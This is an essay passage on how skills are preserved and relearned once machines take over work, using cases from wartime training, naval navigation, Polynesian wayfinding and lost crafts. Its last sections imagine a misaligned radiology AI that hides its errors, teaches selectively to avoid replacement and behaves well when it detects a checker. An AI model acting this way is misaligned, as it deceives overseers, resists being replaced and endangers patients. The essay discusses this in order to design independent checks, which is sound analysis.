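The programme grew by training people who trained others. A small group at headquarters taught the district staff, who prepared trainers to run courses for supervisors. The supervisors then taught the workers, so a few hundred people at the top could eventually influence the training of many millions. The programme's 1945 final report lists about 23,000 trainers and 1.75 million certificates, about a million of them for Job Instruction. That is about 76 certificates per trainer, or seven or eight groups of ten.

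A pyramid like this can lose quality at every level, as Cambodia's did. Training Within Industry limited the loss by giving every trainer the same detailed manual and telling them to work from it instead of from memory, so even trainers many steps removed from headquarters used the original material. A manual could do this because the course was short, its four steps were the same for every trade, and the supervisors already knew the particular jobs they would teach.

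Headquarters also had an existing method to draw on. Charles Allen, a vocational instructor, had used four similar steps to train shipyard workers during the First World War and published them in 1919. Some large firms had kept their own training departments, and the 1943 bulletin advertises a Western Electric booklet on job instruction for ten cents. The United States still had some very good trade teachers, though fewer than it needed.

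### What ten hours of training achieved

The programme's most famous success was in training lens grinders, who made the glass for gunsights and other military instruments. It reportedly cut their training from about five years to months. Much of the reduction seems to have come from dividing up the trade. Beginners learned a few operations and less skilled workers took over the simpler tasks, so the new grinders didn't learn everything a master knew.

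As a matter of deliberate policy, the War Manpower Commission wanted beginners to reach their highest skill on "a limited operation in the shortest possible time", and it treated the training of all-round craftsmen as a separate task. An apprenticeship took three or four years, and a worker who learned one job after another without one might need two or three times as long to become equally versatile. The case of the lens grinders is good evidence that better teaching and narrower jobs can together speed up training, but it doesn't show that giving a supervisor ten hours of instruction can replace a learner's years of practice.

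The effects on firms are better documented. *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions* (Bianchi and Giorcelli, 2022) uses data on all 11,575 firms that applied to the programme. Firms that received training performed better for years afterwards, and so did others in their supply chains. A replication by Lima, Moeller and colleagues (2023) reproduced the main findings and put the gain in sales at 5.3% in the first year, 21.7% after eight years and 16% after ten.

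Every firm in the data had applied for the programme, so differences in ambition are less likely to explain the results. But the study measures the programme as a whole, and Bianchi and Giorcelli found that the different kinds of training reinforced one another, which makes it hard to say how much Job Instruction contributed. Sales are also an indirect measure of teaching. They might have risen because supervisors trained people better, and the long duration of the gains would fit supervisors who kept using the method and passed it on, but managers reorganising the work could equally explain the rise.

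### Which case a delegating society would resemble

If a country delegated only its teaching to AI, its position would be close to that of the United States in 1940. Its radiologists would read X-rays every day without help but would never have taught anyone. A short course could show them how to break down a reading, pick out the key points and check that a trainee had understood. They would be ready to teach within weeks, though each trainee would still need years of practice and one radiologist could supervise only a few at a time. The American case is good evidence that recovering from the loss of teaching skill alone would not be very hard, at least in occupations where people can learn one operation at a time.

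A country that had delegated both the work and the teaching would be closer to Cambodia. Ten hours of Job Instruction would do little for a person who had only ever approved an AI's readings. Such a person, if asked to write down the key points of reading a chest X-ray, might remember much of what the AI had explained, but not which shadows had misled them and how they found out. Bainbridge's point that operators' knowledge develops only through use and feedback applies here. The country would need to find practitioners before it could train instructors, and it might have to borrow them from other countries.

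The five-step argument therefore depends on its fourth step, that other sectors delegate their own work at the same time. Without that step, the argument describes a shortage that a well-run programme could correct quite quickly. The American case did include some disuse, since apprenticeship had lapsed for ten years, but most of the workers who had trained apprentices in the 1920s were still available in 1940. They would not have been available after a lapse of thirty years.

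### Where the comparison fails

In several ways Cambodia was worse off than a rich country dependent on AI would be. Cambodia had lost most of its school buildings and a large part of its population, people were hungry, and fighting continued in some areas until 1998. The rich country would have healthy students, working universities, recordings of past experts and money to pay people to learn. It would probably also have far longer to prepare, since retirement alone would take about thirty years to remove a generation that had learned to teach without AI, while Cambodia lost its teachers in under four.

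Slow loss also has a disadvantage, because people may not notice it. In Phnom Penh in 1979 it was obvious that the teachers had gone, and the government made schools its top priority. A country whose teachers all depended on AI would still have a full staff and normal lessons. It might not find out that they couldn't teach unaided until the AI failed, and by then the people who could have trained them might have retired.

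It also helped Cambodia that the interruption was short. Surviving doctors and teachers could remember how to do their jobs, and the medical students of 1975 were only a few years older when they returned to finish their courses. In the medical literature's terms, they were deskilled at worst. After thirty years of delegation to AI, most of the workforce would be never-skilled, and there would be no half-trained students to start with.

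At first, Cambodian schools mostly had to teach reading and arithmetic, which nearly every educated adult knows, so Cambodia could recruit teachers from the general population. Few adults could teach subjects like radiology or structural engineering, and for these the country depended on Vietnamese and Soviet professors.

Vietnam could send those professors because it had kept its own universities going. A single country that delegated too much to AI could probably bring in teachers from a neighbour, as Cambodia did, if it accepted the neighbour's terms. But if its neighbours had adopted the same AI systems in the same decades, they would have few teachers to send.

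## Stopping, restarting and preserving the teaching of a skill

A country that wants to revive a skill doesn't need to borrow a neighbour's teachers if one of its own institutions has never stopped teaching it. The US Navy had such an institution to turn to when it brought back celestial navigation, which it had dropped because satellites did the job better.

A sailor navigating by the stars measures a star's height above the horizon with a sextant and notes the exact time. An almanac gives the star's position in the sky at that moment. The sailor uses this information to calculate a line on the chart that the ship must be on. Lines from two or more stars cross at the ship's position, called a fix. According to the Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation*, a skilled navigator can find the ship's position to within about 1.5 miles, whereas by 1995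 GPS was accurate to within feet.

### How the Navy stopped and started again

The Navy wanted the teaching time for a complicated electronic chart system that young officers had to learn. In Michigan Public's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers*, Rear Admiral Michael White, who headed the Navy's training, explains that "we don't have infinite training time available."

Sources disagree about when the Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation. The Los Angeles Times reports that it cut the course in 1998, after more than a century, while *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), an article by the Academy's press office, gives 2006. Both could be right if the full course ended in 1998 and a few lessons continued until 2006. The Navy dropped the subject from its officer training at other universities in 2000, and the fleet stopped all training in it in 2006.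 Teaching resumed for ships' navigators in 2011 and at the Academy in 2015.

By then the Navy was worried that an enemy could jam or hack GPS, or shoot down its satellites. Arneson considers ordinary faults, such as electrical failures, more likely than cyberattacks. White also wanted officers to understand navigation well enough not to follow a screen blindly. The chart system had become easier to use, so officers needed less training on it.

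The Navy didn't have to rediscover celestial navigation because people still knew how to do it. The US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for commercial ships, had never stopped teaching it, and its instructor Timothy Tisch shared materials to help the Naval Academy rebuild its programme. The Navy also still had people who had learned before the break. Naval Today's *USS Bonhomme Richard sailors navigate by the stars* describes a sailor named Fox who taught the skill to the ship's quartermasters, enlisted sailors who help to navigate and who had never had a classroom course in it.

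For ships' navigators, the gap in teaching lasted only five years. If officers served for twenty years each and their start dates were evenly spread, three quarters of the trained officers serving when the gap began would still have been serving when it ended. The Navy's experience is therefore good evidence about restarting early, but little evidence about restarting after a whole generation has retired.

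### What the restored training achieved

At first the Naval Academy restored only three hours of theory on navigating by the stars, within a longer navigation course. HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars* notes that students probably wouldn't be able to plot a course that way immediately.

A much better test came in February 2022, when USS Essex sailed more than 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to California without its navigators using GPS or any other electronic aid. O'Donnell and Chlaupek (2025), who navigated the ship together, describe the voyage in *Ships must practice celestial navigation*. The ship was five nautical miles off its planned track on the first day, stayed within two after that, and was within one as it reached San Diego. Clouds twice kept the navigators from getting a position fix for more than 15 hours. Both spent about 18 hours a day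 on or near the bridge, and the calculations took three to four hours a day.

Sailors in another room followed the ship on GPS and would have intervened if it had strayed ten nautical miles from its track, but they never had to.

The voyage took a lot of preparation. The U.S. Navy's *Stars Guide Essex Home* says that Caroline Chlaupek, then called Stanton, had been teaching the crew celestial navigation since she joined the ship in April 2021. On two earlier ocean crossings, the crew had plotted their position by hand and checked it against GPS. Her co-navigator, Walter O'Donnell, teaches the subject at the Navy's school for surface officers. The voyage shows that a crew can regain the skill under two experts, but not how well a ship without such experts would manage.

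Most ships seem to practise much less. Since 2015 Navy rules have required every ship to complete a celestial navigation exercise every day. O'Donnell has asked more than 1,000 students on his navigator courses whether they had ever done one, and fewer than half had. Most admitted it was the first thing they dropped when paperwork piled up. The Coast Guard has a similar problem. Its policy requires the largest ships to stay proficient, but according to the U.S. Naval Institute, most of their sextants get more attention during the annual inventory than from officers on watch.

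The Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet* reports that by 2026 the Navy had extended the navigators' course from five weeks to seven and ordered all ships to practise on ocean crossings. Pass rates among enlisted sailors had risen by 17%. The Navy had restored lessons quickly, but fifteen years after officers' training returned, it was still trying to make practice routine.

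### The Navigation Foundation

A group of experienced navigators had started The Navigation Foundation in 1981, well before the Navy stopped teaching, to keep the skill alive in case the country needed it. Terry Carraway, a retired Navy captain and one of the founders, thought the government might have to shut GPS down in a national emergency because enemies could use it too. The volunteers published a quarterly newsletter, helped develop teaching materials and gave prizes at the Naval Academy. Carraway told the Los Angeles Times that the Foundation had more than 500 navigators at its peak.

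The Navigation Foundation had few successors for its leaders. Its publication *The Navigator's Newsletter* (2005) reports that only two of the original directors were left. Most of the volunteers were Second World War and Korean War veterans, and Carraway found it very hard to replace them with unpaid volunteers who had the same experience. A reserve that recruits mostly from one generation loses its members at about the same time, while a workforce of mixed ages shrinks gradually.

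Carraway later said that the Foundation disbanded in 2002 because "the old celestial navigators all passed away". The date seems wrong, since the newsletter was still appearing in 2008 and, according to the Foundation's website, its corporate structure ended in January 2009. In 2005 the Foundation still claimed some 500 active members, but some were new to navigation, and probably far fewer than 500 could have taught the Navy's officers.

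The newsletter also shows how an expert can help a beginner. Gayle Stone, a member who was learning from a book of practice problems, kept getting wrong answers. The almanac lists how far north or south the moon is at each hour, and the navigator has to adjust that figure for the minutes since then, adding if the figure is rising and subtracting if it is falling. Stone always added. This had worked for Stone's own sightings in March 2005, when the figure was rising, which hid the mistake. In one practice problem, Stone added 7.2 miles instead of subtracting them, which put the answer out by 14.4 miles. Roger Jones, the other surviving director, went through Stone's work and explained how to work out whether to add or subtract.

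The Foundation put all its newsletters online for free. They preserve exchanges like this one, but they can't check a new learner's arithmetic.

### Mau Piailug and the revival in Hawaii

Hawaiians started from a much harder position than the Navy, because nobody in Hawaii could still guide a canoe across the open ocean without instruments. In the 1970s the newly founded Polynesian Voyaging Society built Hōkūleʻa, a double-hulled canoe, partly to test whether Polynesians could have settled the Pacific deliberately. The society recruited Mau Piailug, one of a handful of living master navigators, from Satawal, a tiny island in Micronesia more than 3,000 miles away. In 1976 he guided the canoe about 2,500 miles to Tahiti, using the stars, the swells and other natural signs.

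Piailug then went home, and Hawaii still had no navigator of its own. Nainoa Thompson, a young Hawaiian who had sailed on the return voyage, began teaching himself to navigate by watching the sky and spending long hours in a planetarium. In 1978 the canoe capsized and a crew member died trying to get help. Thompson asked Piailug to come back and train him, and in 1980 Thompson navigated to Tahiti himself.

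In terms of the rebuilding formula, Hawaii began with one borrowed trainer, who needed only a few years to train another. Growth was slow after that, and Piailug did not initiate Thompson and four other Hawaiians as master navigators until 2007, in the first such ceremony on Satawal for more than fifty years. But many less senior navigators had learned by then, mostly from Hawaiians, and the revival continued after Piailug died in 2010. Hōkūleʻa sailed around the world between 2014 and 2017.

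The revival may have depended on Piailug a little less than it seems. A few other Micronesian masters were alive, though custom discouraged them from teaching outsiders, and Thompson had made some progress alone. Piailug was willing to break with custom because few young people on his own island wanted to learn. The skill Hawaii regained also differed somewhat from the one it had lost, since Piailug taught a Micronesian tradition and Thompson adapted it, designing his own star compass.

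### South Korea's AI textbooks

South Korea withdrew official backing for AI textbooks while its teachers were still in place. Its schools began using the books for mathematics, English and computer science in March 2025. They were meant to adapt lessons to each pupil. Rest of World reports that publishers had 12 months to develop them, compared with 18 for a printed textbook, and that the review took three months instead of nine. Pupils, parents and teachers complained about factual errors, privacy, screen time and extra work. The government had made the books voluntary before the launch. Choi (2025) explains in *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* that the National Assembly stripped the books of their official textbook status in August, which also cut off the funding that schools used to pay for them. The share of schools using them fell from 37% to 19%.

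Schools could drop the AI textbooks without retraining anyone, because teachers had used them for only one term. The losses were financial, as the government had spent more than 1.2 trillion won (about $850 million) and publishers about 800 billion won. *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접* (박, 2026) reports that publishers have since laid off developers, and that two of them cut research spending by 37% and 66% in a year when their sales and profits rose. *'AIDT' 선택 도입 취소소송 1심 각하…발행사들 "항소 검토* (이데일리, 2026) reports that a court dismissed publishers' challenge to the decision to make the books voluntary.

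A later reversal would probably have been harder. The Asia Business Daily cites projections that subscription fees would rise from 336 billion won in 2025 to 1.07 trillion in 2028, so publishers would have had far more income to defend. Even in 2025, the retreat followed a change of president, and opinion divided along party lines. In the conservative city of Daegu, 98% of schools used an AI textbook for at least one subject, compared with 8% in more liberal Sejong, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *South Korea slows down AI education*.

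South Korea's retreat from official AI textbooks was not meant to protect teachers' skills, and the country has not retreated from AI in general. Financial News' *6 out of 10 teachers use generative AI* (2026) reports that 62.9% of 1,659 teachers surveyed used it in lessons and assessment. The Korea Times' *Gov't to provide free access to paid versions of generative AI services* (2026) reports that the government will pay for university students to use premium AI services from March 2027. Teachers may therefore go on delegating lesson planning to AI even though the textbooks have mostly gone.

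One new policy may give some teachers more practice. 교육부's *인공지능(AI) 교과, 교원이 주도하여 교육자료부터 인정교과서까지 만든다* (2026) announces that serving teachers will write the textbooks for 16 AI-related school subjects. They will analyse the curriculum and decide how to divide it into units, the kind of work an AI planner would otherwise do for them.

### Paying for junior posts

Governments could limit the accuracy of AI, or favour tools that coach human tutors over tools that replace them. They could also let AI do most of the work and pay enough people to keep practising and teaching the skill.

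In the earlier example of the junior accountant, a subsidy of $25,000 a year would let the firm break even once AI did half of the junior's work. Subsidizing 10,000 such posts would cost $250 million a year. An industry could share the cost through a levy, which would have to be 1.25% of payroll if there were one junior for every $2 million of payroll.

US medicine already works partly in this way. Taxpayers pay much of the cost of training hospital residents, and the Government Accountability Office counted more than $14.5 billion of federal spending on it in 2015. In England, large employers have had to pay a levy of 0.5% of their payroll into an apprenticeship fund since 2017, but the number of people starting apprenticeships fell from about 500,000 a year to under 350,000, and employers spent much of the money on staff they already had. A levy meant to preserve expertise would have to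 pay only for beginners.

Even a beginner in a protected post may not learn much. The trainee surgeons whom Beane observed kept their posts when robots arrived, but they mostly watched. The subsidy would need a rule about the work itself, such as requiring trainee radiologists to write down their own reading of each X-ray before seeing the AI's.

If AI remains reliable, the subsidy could also pay to train people for careers that no longer exist. That would waste public money and be unfair to the juniors, who would have spent years training. The risk is smaller in occupations where a person is still legally responsible for the result, because these will need some experts whatever AI can do.

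### Regular practice without AI

Airlines have the longest experience of keeping up a skill for a task that a machine usually does. US rules require airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, which can be in a simulator. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, also advised airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions were suitable. Since 2019 it has required airlines to train pilots in manual flying for specific problems, such as unreliable airspeed readings.

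In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was rusty but mostly intact. They had much more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. The study didn't compare pilots under different practice rules, so it can't show how much practice is enough, but it suggests that people should practise the thinking as well as the movements. For a teacher, that would mean predicting pupils' mistakes without AI as well as giving lessons without it.

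Practice like this would take time. In the English trial, ChatGPT saved science teachers about 25 minutes a week. If they planned without it every fourth week, they would give up about four hours of that saving over a school year. Schools could reduce other duties by the same amount. Otherwise, teachers would have to practice in their own time and would probably start to skip it, as the Navy's navigators did.

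Pupils would presumably lose little from one lesson planned without AI, but patients could be worse off if their doctor worked without it. USS Essex dealt with this kind of risk by having navigators work without GPS while others monitored it and stood ready to intervene. A doctor could similarly examine a patient unaided and record the findings before an AI system checked them. The patient would still benefit from the AI, and the hospital would pay for the extra minutes.

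### Testing whether teachers can teach alone

A government could test a sample of its teachers without AI. In the hypothetical workforce of 3,000 teachers, testing 300 chosen at random would estimate, to within about six percentage points, the share who could still plan and teach a lesson alone. At half a day each, this would take 150 working days, plus the examiners' time. The government could repeat the test every few years and act if the share fell.

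In the United States, people who want to teach celestial navigation must already be certified sailing instructors. Those without a Coast Guard endorsement must also score at least 90% in a navigation exam, according to US Sailing's *Celestial Navigation*. These requirements cover both teaching and the skill itself, but many people can pass an exam and never practise again.

Such a test would not preserve the skill by itself, and there seems to be no evidence yet on whether schools would respond to a bad result. Teachers might reasonably object to being judged on work that their job no longer includes. Anonymous results would partly address this objection, because the purpose is to measure the country's capacity rather than rate individuals. The test is useful even to people who doubt that the skill will ever be needed, since it is a cheap way to find out whether the skill is disappearing.

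### A paid reserve of instructors

The Navigation Foundation relied on volunteers, but a government could pay for a reserve of instructors. Part-time members of the US military reserves usually train for a weekend a month and two weeks a year, about 39 days a year in all. If 500 instructors did the same for $400 a day, their pay would come to $7.8 million a year. If each instructor served for thirty years, the reserve would have to recruit about 17 a year. It would also have to give them beginners to teach, since practising on one another wouldn't show them what beginners get wrong.

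The only case here is the unpaid Foundation, so there is no direct evidence that a paid reserve would last longer. Pay would make recruitment easier, but recruits would still need somewhere to learn the skill. Once AI has done a job for thirty years, the reserve would have to train its own recruits from the beginning, and 39 days a year is very little time for a subject like radiology. The reserve would suit teachers and professionals who use the skill in their main job or have recently retired from it.

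### One institution that keeps teaching the old way

The Merchant Marine Academy kept teaching celestial navigation because its students needed it, not for the Navy's sake. International standards require officers of merchant ships to be able to find their position from the sun and stars. The burden fell mainly on the students, who could have spent those hours learning something else. Cal Poly Maritime Academy in California also still has its cadets practise with sextants. A licensing rule like this costs a government little because it creates demand for the teaching, which several institutions then meet.

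The carpenters of Japan's Ise Shrine also have a lasting source of work. They rebuild the main buildings every twenty years, often enough for many to take part first as learners and later as teachers. The 2013 rebuilding cost roughly 55 billion yen, much of it from donations. Worshippers want the new buildings for their own sake, which protects the craft even though modern builders could build something similar more cheaply. A medical school that taught unaided X-ray reading would need patients and students who preferred it, or a permanent subsidy.

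A single institution might also be too small to preserve a skill. A few dozen radiologists at one school could be below the critical population size in Henrich's model. If so, they could teach for decades and still get gradually worse. The model is disputed, but it is a reason to spread the work over several institutions that exchange staff.

### Skills that nobody may need

All these measures are a kind of insurance, which can be worth paying for even if it is never used. The decision depends on the yearly cost, the chance of needing the skill in a given year, and how much harm it would then prevent. If the chance is 1% a year, the reserve of 500 instructors is worth its $7.8 million a year if it would prevent at least $780 million of harm when needed. The 10,000 subsidised junior posts would have to prevent $25 billion, less whatever the juniors' training was worth in the meantime. If the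 chance is 0.1%, the harm prevented would have to be ten times as large in both cases.

Nobody knows how likely people are to need a skill again after machines take it over, and the likelihood differs greatly between skills. Few people would pay to keep engineers fluent with slide rules. The Navy spends weeks teaching celestial navigation because an enemy would have a strong motive to attack GPS in a war. A long failure of every AI system that can read an X-ray seems less likely, but it would do serious harm. Radiology also takes years to learn, while a ship's crew can learn to use a sextant in months. The skills that take longest to relearn are also the most expensive to preserve, because each person kept in reserve needs the same long training.

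## Learning without human teachers: texts, experiment and stored AI

Paying to preserve a skill makes less sense if people could relearn it without a teacher. Under the rebuilding formula, a country with no trainers can recover only if somebody becomes the first trainer by learning the skill from books, trial and error, an AI system or some other source. People have sometimes relearned skills this way, and have sometimes failed even with detailed instructions.

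### Stone tools

Stone toolmaking is the best example of success. Johnson, Behm and colleagues (1978), in *A History of Flint-Knapping Experimentation, 1838-1976*, report that by 1880 experimenters had solved what they saw as the main problems. They had learned that ancient toolmakers struck one stone with another, and that later ones might finish a tool by pressing off small flakes with an antler tip. But English craftsmen still made flints for guns, and some Aboriginal Australians and Native Americans still made stone points, so the experimenters lacked teachers for particular techniques more than for the whole craft.

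One lost technique produced the Folsom point, a thin spearhead that North American hunters made more than 10,000 years ago. The maker removed a long flake from each face, which left a channel on both sides. In one museum specimen, the stone between the channels is only about two millimetres thick. Removing the flake can easily snap the point. In *A Stoneworker's Approach to Analyzing and Replicating the Lindenmeier Folsom* (1966), the Idaho stoneworker Don Crabtree recalls hearing about these points in about 1928, obtaining one several years later and then failing to copy it for ten years.

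Crabtree learned a lot from a museum's unfinished points, which he first saw in 1963. Their tips were thick and polished, which suggested that the makers had rested them on something solid. Crabtree had avoided doing this because he expected it to crush the stone. When he tried it, he broke fewer tips, and so did another stoneworker he told about the idea.

Crabtree tried eleven methods. To pass, a method had to remove the flake and leave the same scars on the copy as on the original. Two methods passed, and a third looked promising. Even so, he thought no living stoneworker had really mastered the technique, and University of Texas' *Researchers try to replicate tool making techniques of prehistoric Americans* (1999) describes archaeologists still working on it more than thirty years later. We can't tell from the scars which of the two methods the original makers used, but someone who only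 needed a spear wouldn't need to know.

Once a few people had the skill, others could learn it from them. In *Flaking Stone with Wooden Implements*, Crabtree (1970) writes that he worked both independently and with two French archaeologists, François Bordes and Jacques Tixier. *The Corbiac Blade Technique and Other Experiments* (Bordes and Crabtree, 1969) describes two weeks in 1967 when the two men copied ancient tools and compared the results with the originals. A stoneworker who writes on the website PrimTech had taught himself as a student, using only a simple and inaccurate diagram. His skills advanced greatly when he watched and worked with all three men in 1969, though he credits the tools they introduced him to more than their techniques.

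### Fencing from old manuals

Nobody was left to teach medieval European sword fighting, but manuals survive, the oldest from the early fourteenth century. Walczak (2002), in *The Importance of Studying Historical Treatises*, concludes that studying them is the only reasonable way to reconstruct it. Enthusiasts were giving demonstrations by the 1890s, and groups all over the world now practise it. They test their readings of a passage with a partner and replica weapons, and drop those that don't fit the text or don't work. The archaeologist Maciej Talaga, in *Moving the Past*, argues that practice within the limits set by texts and objects should gradually get closer to the historical skill. Where it doesn't, the failure may reveal a difference between past and present that nobody had noticed.

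In *Limits of Understanding in the Study of Lost Martial Arts*, the historian Eric Burkart (2016) thinks the results are modern inventions. The manuals contain little about how to perform the techniques they mention, so today's fencers fill the gaps with habits from modern fighting. Medieval fighters may also have been physically capable of different things after a lifetime of different work and training. Burkart compares the dispute to one among musicologists about whether anyone can recreate the sound of medieval music from incomplete notation.

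Experiments can settle some of the questions. In *How well did late medieval armoured fighters move?*, the historian Daniel Jaquet measures how far armour restricts movement and how much energy wearing it takes. Such measurements can rule out techniques that nobody could perform in armour, but they can't identify which technique a particular master taught.

Burkart's objection is more serious for history than for relearning. A country that wants doctors to read X-rays again needs correct diagnoses, whether or not the new doctors examine an image in the same order as their predecessors. Fencers also can't safely test whether their version works, because a move that wins a bout with blunt swords might get the fencer killed with sharp ones.

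### A Dutch anatomy book in Japan

In 1771 the Japanese physician Sugita Genpaku and a colleague took copies of a Dutch anatomy book to the dissection of an executed criminal. They couldn't read the text, but they could compare the pictures with the body. In his 1815 memoir *Rangaku kotohajime*, Sugita recalls that the pictures matched perfectly and that the traditional medical books were wrong about the lungs, liver, stomach and intestines. The physicians then checked some bones lying on the ground, which also matched the Dutch book.

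Sugita and his friends decided to translate the book. More Than Tokyo quotes his description of their first day, when he felt as if they had put to sea in "a boat without a rudder or an oar". One of them, Maeno Ryōtaku, knew a little Dutch. According to the National Diet Library's *Kaitai shinsho*, they worked on the translation from 1771 to 1774. It contained many mistakes, and a later scholar published a revised version in 1826.

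These physicians were learning something new to Japan, so they weren't strictly relearning, but they faced the same difficulty of having a book and nobody to explain it. The 90-year-old man who cut up the body had done many dissections and gave them some help. He pointed out parts he couldn't name but had found in every body, and the physicians later used the Dutch charts to identify them as the main arteries and veins and the adrenal glands. He also said that doctors at earlier dissections had never seemed puzzled or asked about particular organs. Those doctors had seen the same organs as Sugita but had no rival account to compare with the traditional one.

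The book taught anatomy, but doctors needed much more than that to be able to operate. *Medical Education and Practice at Early Juntendo During the First Three Generations*, a history of one Japanese medical school, names three later breakthroughs that all involved going to learn from people. The school's founder studied Dutch in Nagasaki from 1835 to 1838 with former pupils of a European physician, his successor trained under a Dutch doctor from 1860 to 1862, and the next director studied in Germany from 1869 to 1875. The translation therefore gave Japanese medicine a start, but the field advanced much further through teachers.

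### The laser that nobody built from a paper

Physicists in the early 1970s had far better written instructions than Sugita, but still needed help. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied attempts to copy a new gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. The hard part was getting electricity to pass evenly through the gas instead of jumping across it as a spark. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the laser in 1970, and in the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to.

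Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories with working lasers had visited or telephoned people who had already built one, or had hired staff from a laboratory that had one. Anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

Some of the difficulty was deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". A later article was unusually complete, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. But an American laboratory that wanted to follow it first phoned the authors to ask whether the measurements had to be so exact, and changed the electrode material because of the call.

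The builders also didn't fully understand what made their lasers work. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. Another laboratory tried to follow the equations but couldn't make the electrodes. A different British group had filed theirs roughly to shape, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimates that sharing this knowledge could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

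The same thing happened with a measurement of how long sapphire keeps vibrating. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that other scientists took about twenty years to repeat a Russian result, and stresses the importance of personal contact. Collins also suggests that adding a little more information to experimental reports would help, so some of what looks like tacit knowledge may be knowledge that could be written down but hasn't been.

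MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if nuclear weapons design stopped and the designers had no successors to teach, the weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" have been uninvented. Developing them again would partly require reinvention. This supports the claim that documents alone don't preserve a skill, but reinvention is possible, and people who know that something once worked have an advantage over the original inventors.

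Collins doesn't rule out reinvention either. The Canadians had no one to copy, and one British and one French laboratory were at most six months behind them in building a more advanced version.

### Why some skills come back without teachers

It helps if learners can see quickly whether they have succeeded, if failure is cheap and if they already have related skills. The laser builders had most of these advantages:

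| Skill | How learners could tell | Cost of a failed attempt | What they already had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folsom points | Compare the scars with an original | A stone and up to several hours | General stoneworking |
| Medieval fencing | Try it on a partner, though not with sharp swords | Bruises | Modern fencing and wrestling |
| Dutch anatomy | Compare the book with a body | Months of mistranslation | Medical practice, a little Dutch |
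| Gas laser | See whether it works | Days or weeks of work, some equipment | Laser physics, a laboratory |

One difference is how much a failure reveals about its cause. The marks on a broken Folsom point showed Crabtree whether he had pushed at the wrong angle or supported the tip badly, but a laser that doesn't work looks much the same whatever the fault. Collins mentions a British group that built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't explain why theirs failed, and gave up.

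The laboratories also had less reason to persist than Crabtree, because they could phone somebody. Collins studied them about eighteen months after the first news of the laser. Crabtree would also have counted as a failure after eighteen months, or even ten years. The laser study is therefore strong evidence that contact with a practitioner saves time, but much weaker evidence that people could never have succeeded without it.

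The radiologists in the opening example might do better than the argument assumes, since their country still has millions of archived X-rays. A beginner could write down a reading and then check it against the biopsy or what later happened to the patient. At five minutes each, 10,000 images would take about 830 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work. But the recorded diagnoses would have to come from a source other than the AI, or beginners would only learn to agree with it. Even with such records, beginners would find out that they had missed a tumour but not what they should have looked for.

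Surgery is much less promising to learn without a teacher, because a surgeon's mistakes harm the patient. Ocean navigation is similar, since an error can kill a whole crew, and Hawaiians turned to Mau Piailug to teach them.

Some parts of teaching seem fairly easy to relearn by trial and error. A teacher can find out within minutes whether a pupil still thinks 0.35 is larger than 0.8, and one bad lesson does little harm. Course design is harder to relearn, since it may take years to see that pupils learned fractions in the wrong order. Relearning a skill therefore does not always require teachers. For many skills, a lack of teachers would make the results less certain and relearning slower, by an amount that depends on the skill.

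### If AI can teach and people trust it

AI could be the first trainer that the rebuilding formula requires. A country with a working and trustworthy AI might still want human radiologists, perhaps as a backup or because patients prefer them. Trials have found that some AI tutors teach well, so losing human teachers would be a much smaller obstacle. The country would mainly need to make sure that its first graduates could work and teach without the AI.

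In his 1985 book *Changing Order*, Collins adds that no scientist in the laser study built the laser by learning from a "middle man", someone who knew about the device but hadn't built one. This suggests that an AI that explains surgery from books and videos would struggle to teach it, since the AI is in a similar position unless it also controls a surgical robot.

An AI that reads X-rays has experience of the job, but it may do it differently from a person. If it relies on patterns too faint for people to see, it can't teach them to see those patterns. Its students would need a method suited to human vision, and the best descriptions of such a method might be in textbooks from before AI.

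### If AI can teach but people don't trust it

Suppose investigators discover that the AI reading a country's X-rays has been hiding some of its mistakes. Such an AI would be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The country wants its doctors to take over again, but the same AI is the best radiology teacher available.

Distrust matters most in such scenarios because it is why people are relearning the skill. After an ordinary breakdown, a repaired system or an old copy could teach them. But a misaligned system might teach badly to keep competent doctors from replacing it. It could teach almost everything correctly and leave out only the signs that would reveal its errors. Its students would still pass any exam it set and feel well prepared.

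People would therefore need independent ways to check what the AI taught. Sugita and his colleague didn't have to trust the Dutch anatomist because they could look at a body. A radiology student could check what the AI taught against biopsies, and a programmer can run the code. Checking is harder when the result takes years to appear, as with advice on preventing disease, or when a test would be dangerous.

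Surviving experts could also check a sample of the lessons. If a fraction f of lessons contains a harmful error, and an expert who reads such a lesson notices the error with probability c, the chance of finding at least one error in n randomly chosen lessons is

1 − (1 − fc)ⁿ

If 1% of lessons are harmful and an expert recognises every harmful lesson they read, they must check about 300 lessons to have a 95% chance of finding one. An expert who recognises only half of the harmful lessons must check about 600, and one who recognises a tenth must check about 3,000. A checker who can't recognise harmful lessons won't find any, however many they read.

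One expert could check 600 lessons in about fifteen weeks, at an hour per lesson. A dozen retired radiologists could check a course for thousands of doctors, far more than they could train in person. Even a few remaining experts would therefore be much more valuable than the number of students they could teach suggests. If none remained, the country would have nobody to check the lessons or to teach.

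Sampling has two weaknesses when the teacher might be deceptive. A checker may not notice when a lesson is harmful because of what it omits, and an AI tutor that adapts to each student could behave well whenever it recognised a checker. The country could prevent the second problem by recording one set of lessons, checking them and giving them to everybody, but students would lose the instant answers and individual hints that make an AI tutor better than a book.

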